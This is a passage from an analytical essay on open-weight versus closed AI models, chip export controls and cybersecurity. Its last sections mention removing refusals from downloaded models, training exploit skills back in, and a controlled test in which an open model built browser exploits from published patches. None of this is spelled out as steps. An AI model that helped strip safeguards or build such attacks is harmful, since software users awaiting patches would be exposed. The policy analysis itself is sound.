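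Anthropic is well below that ratio. In the first half of 2026, it spent only about 1.1 times as much on research compute as it would have earned without that spending. OpenAI is almost certainly above the ratio, because its losses are so large that it would have little or no profit even if it did no research. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep investors enthusiastic about closed models while helping to improve open ones. The calculation understates the demand for chips from open models, though, because their developers also need chips for research.

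### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, it found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

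| Ability | Measured by | Date in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | December 3 | About 3 months |
| Cybersecurity | AI Security Institute | July | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber work. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025. Both estimates for 2026 predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That model matched Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's December tests, and its weights were released about five months after Mythos 5.

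All these comparisons probably understate the closed-model companies' lead, because those companies also have unreleased models. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. Vontobel notes that the gap is wider on tests with unpublished questions, which no model can have memorised.

Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about six months, which limits what Anthropic or OpenAI can achieve by restricting a model. Somebody who fails their checks in April can download a model of similar ability in the autumn without an identity check. The delay is useful only if defenders fix enough software in the meantime. Nearly nine in ten of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by early November had no known patch.

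For many attackers, the delay is shorter than the measured gap. The publicly available versions of Claude and GPT normally refuse to carry out attacks, while the AI Security Institute got no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model can therefore be the most useful one available to a criminal even when it is months behind the best closed model.

Providers can still restrict each new model, which keeps the most dangerous current abilities away from most attackers. They also earn a premium in the months before open models catch up, though it shrinks as the gap narrows. A wider gap would make restrictions more effective and closed models more profitable, and American export controls might widen it.

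### What Anthropic and Nvidia say about chips for China

Since October 2022, the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic wants stricter controls. In April 2025, it published a post supporting the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, issued that January, and asked for tighter limits and more money for enforcement. The post mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". That December, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, so smuggling was a real problem even if those particular stories were untrue.

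Anthropic argues on security grounds that powerful AI will bring military power and that a shortage of chips is the main thing holding China back. At Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

In May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and develop their own technology. In his view, the United States is more secure if developers everywhere, including China's many AI researchers, build on American chips and software.

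The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Officials used to refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by default, but since January 15, 2026, they have considered them case by case. According to Baker McKenzie, sellers must certify that the American market has enough supply, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and guard against unauthorised remote use.

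Each company has a commercial interest in its position. Nvidia wants to regain China, a large market. While chips are scarce, it could sell the same hardware elsewhere, so the immediate gain is smaller than the market's size suggests. It has more to lose later if a generation of Chinese developers learns to work without CUDA. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, which Nvidia's customers in other countries can run on its chips. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia warned investors that governments might restrict open models or Chinese ones.

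Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors are slower and if fewer companies bid for chips. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new restrictions on Chinese customers were probably one of several causes. A 7% discount on the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter would have saved it $350 million.

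Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. One of its executives reportedly put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is modest evidence that Anthropic believes its own argument, though it could also profit from it.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers export controls, said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

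Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers compute provided to these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

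The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's figure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. That is a small cluster for a company that trains leading models, and with newer chips it takes even fewer. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them.

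The licence requirement also applies if the owner of chips already abroad begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

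The same rule that tightened American controls on chips also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting AI model weights.

### The effect on Moonshot and the gap

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the company cited by The Business Times. Its competitor Z.AI has missed its November target for a new model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

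These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot may keep some of its access, but they allow a rough estimate of the effect of less frequent releases. If each new Moonshot model arrives two months behind the best closed model, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, then with a release every six months the gap grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. The real effect could be larger, because less compute may also make each model weaker.

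Other developers would limit the effect on the world's supply of open models. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind in December, and Amazon doesn't depend on foreign data centres for its chips. If Amazon kept that pace, the overall gap would stay near six months even if Moonshot published nothing.

The report about Moonshot and the distribution of hardware both support Anthropic's claim that chips limit Chinese developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Until November, avoiding the chip controls was easier than complying with them. Moonshot had rented chips abroad, so its success with so little domestic hardware doesn't necessarily show that the controls are ineffective. Distillation may also have helped, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train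 Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that Chinese developers' growing use of it could undercut the controls.

Moonshot's delays don't contradict Huang's claim, which concerns a longer period. The controls could slow Chinese developers for several years and also give Huawei the customers it needs to become a serious competitor. The delay matters most if the next few years of AI decide the balance of power, but Huawei is the greater concern if the contest lasts decades. The disagreement is mainly about timing, and neither company's profits are evidence of who is right.

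### Whether open-weight models help defenders

A defender who downloads a model doesn't need anyone's approval to use it. A foreign electricity company can search its own code for vulnerabilities without applying to Anthropic, waiting for Washington's consent or sending the code to another company. Nobody can take the model away, as happened to Fable and Mythos users in June. If its owner has removed the refusals, the model also won't block legitimate security work as a suspected attack. Open models can also be cheap, as the UK institute found when it compared their cost with that of closed models.

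Complete privacy costs more. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory and would fit on a server with eight B300 chips. Renting that server at $7.19 per chip-hour costs about $58 an hour, even when it is idle. A small organisation would more likely use a shared service and give up some of the privacy, or run a smaller model that finds fewer flaws.

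Attackers get the same freedom. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations. It linked the hackers to the Chinese state, closed their accounts and warned the targets. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own server, no provider would have seen them.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee ran a controlled test of how an attacker might use this freedom against Firefox. GLM 5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes that users had not yet received and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim, and Firefox has more than 200 million users.

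According to Maier, Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by measuring Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and lowering it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on the UK institute's new simulated networks. An attacker with enough data and compute could also train the skill back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered these risks after the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in October. He thinks people and money are now moving quickly into repairing the internet's software, and he reads reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is responding. But teams would also be overstretched if attackers were winning, so these reports are weak evidence either way.

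How open-weight models affect an organisation's security depends largely on whether it can repair its own software. If a company controls its code, searches it thoroughly with an open-weight model and fixes what it finds within days, an attacker with the same model will rarely find anything new. An organisation that has to wait for a supplier's patch gains little from running the model, and attackers can exploit the flaws while it waits. Hospitals, small utilities and users of unsupported software are mostly in that position. Open-weight models therefore probably help well-staffed defenders and hurt the rest, at least until patches reach users faster.

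Open models can strengthen cybersecurity, as Huang argues, but organisations that already have good engineers benefit first. Anthropic is right that nobody can supervise an open model after its release, but that argument is strongest for abilities that attackers can't yet download. It gives little reason to keep restricting a closed model once an equally capable open one is available, because the restriction mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.
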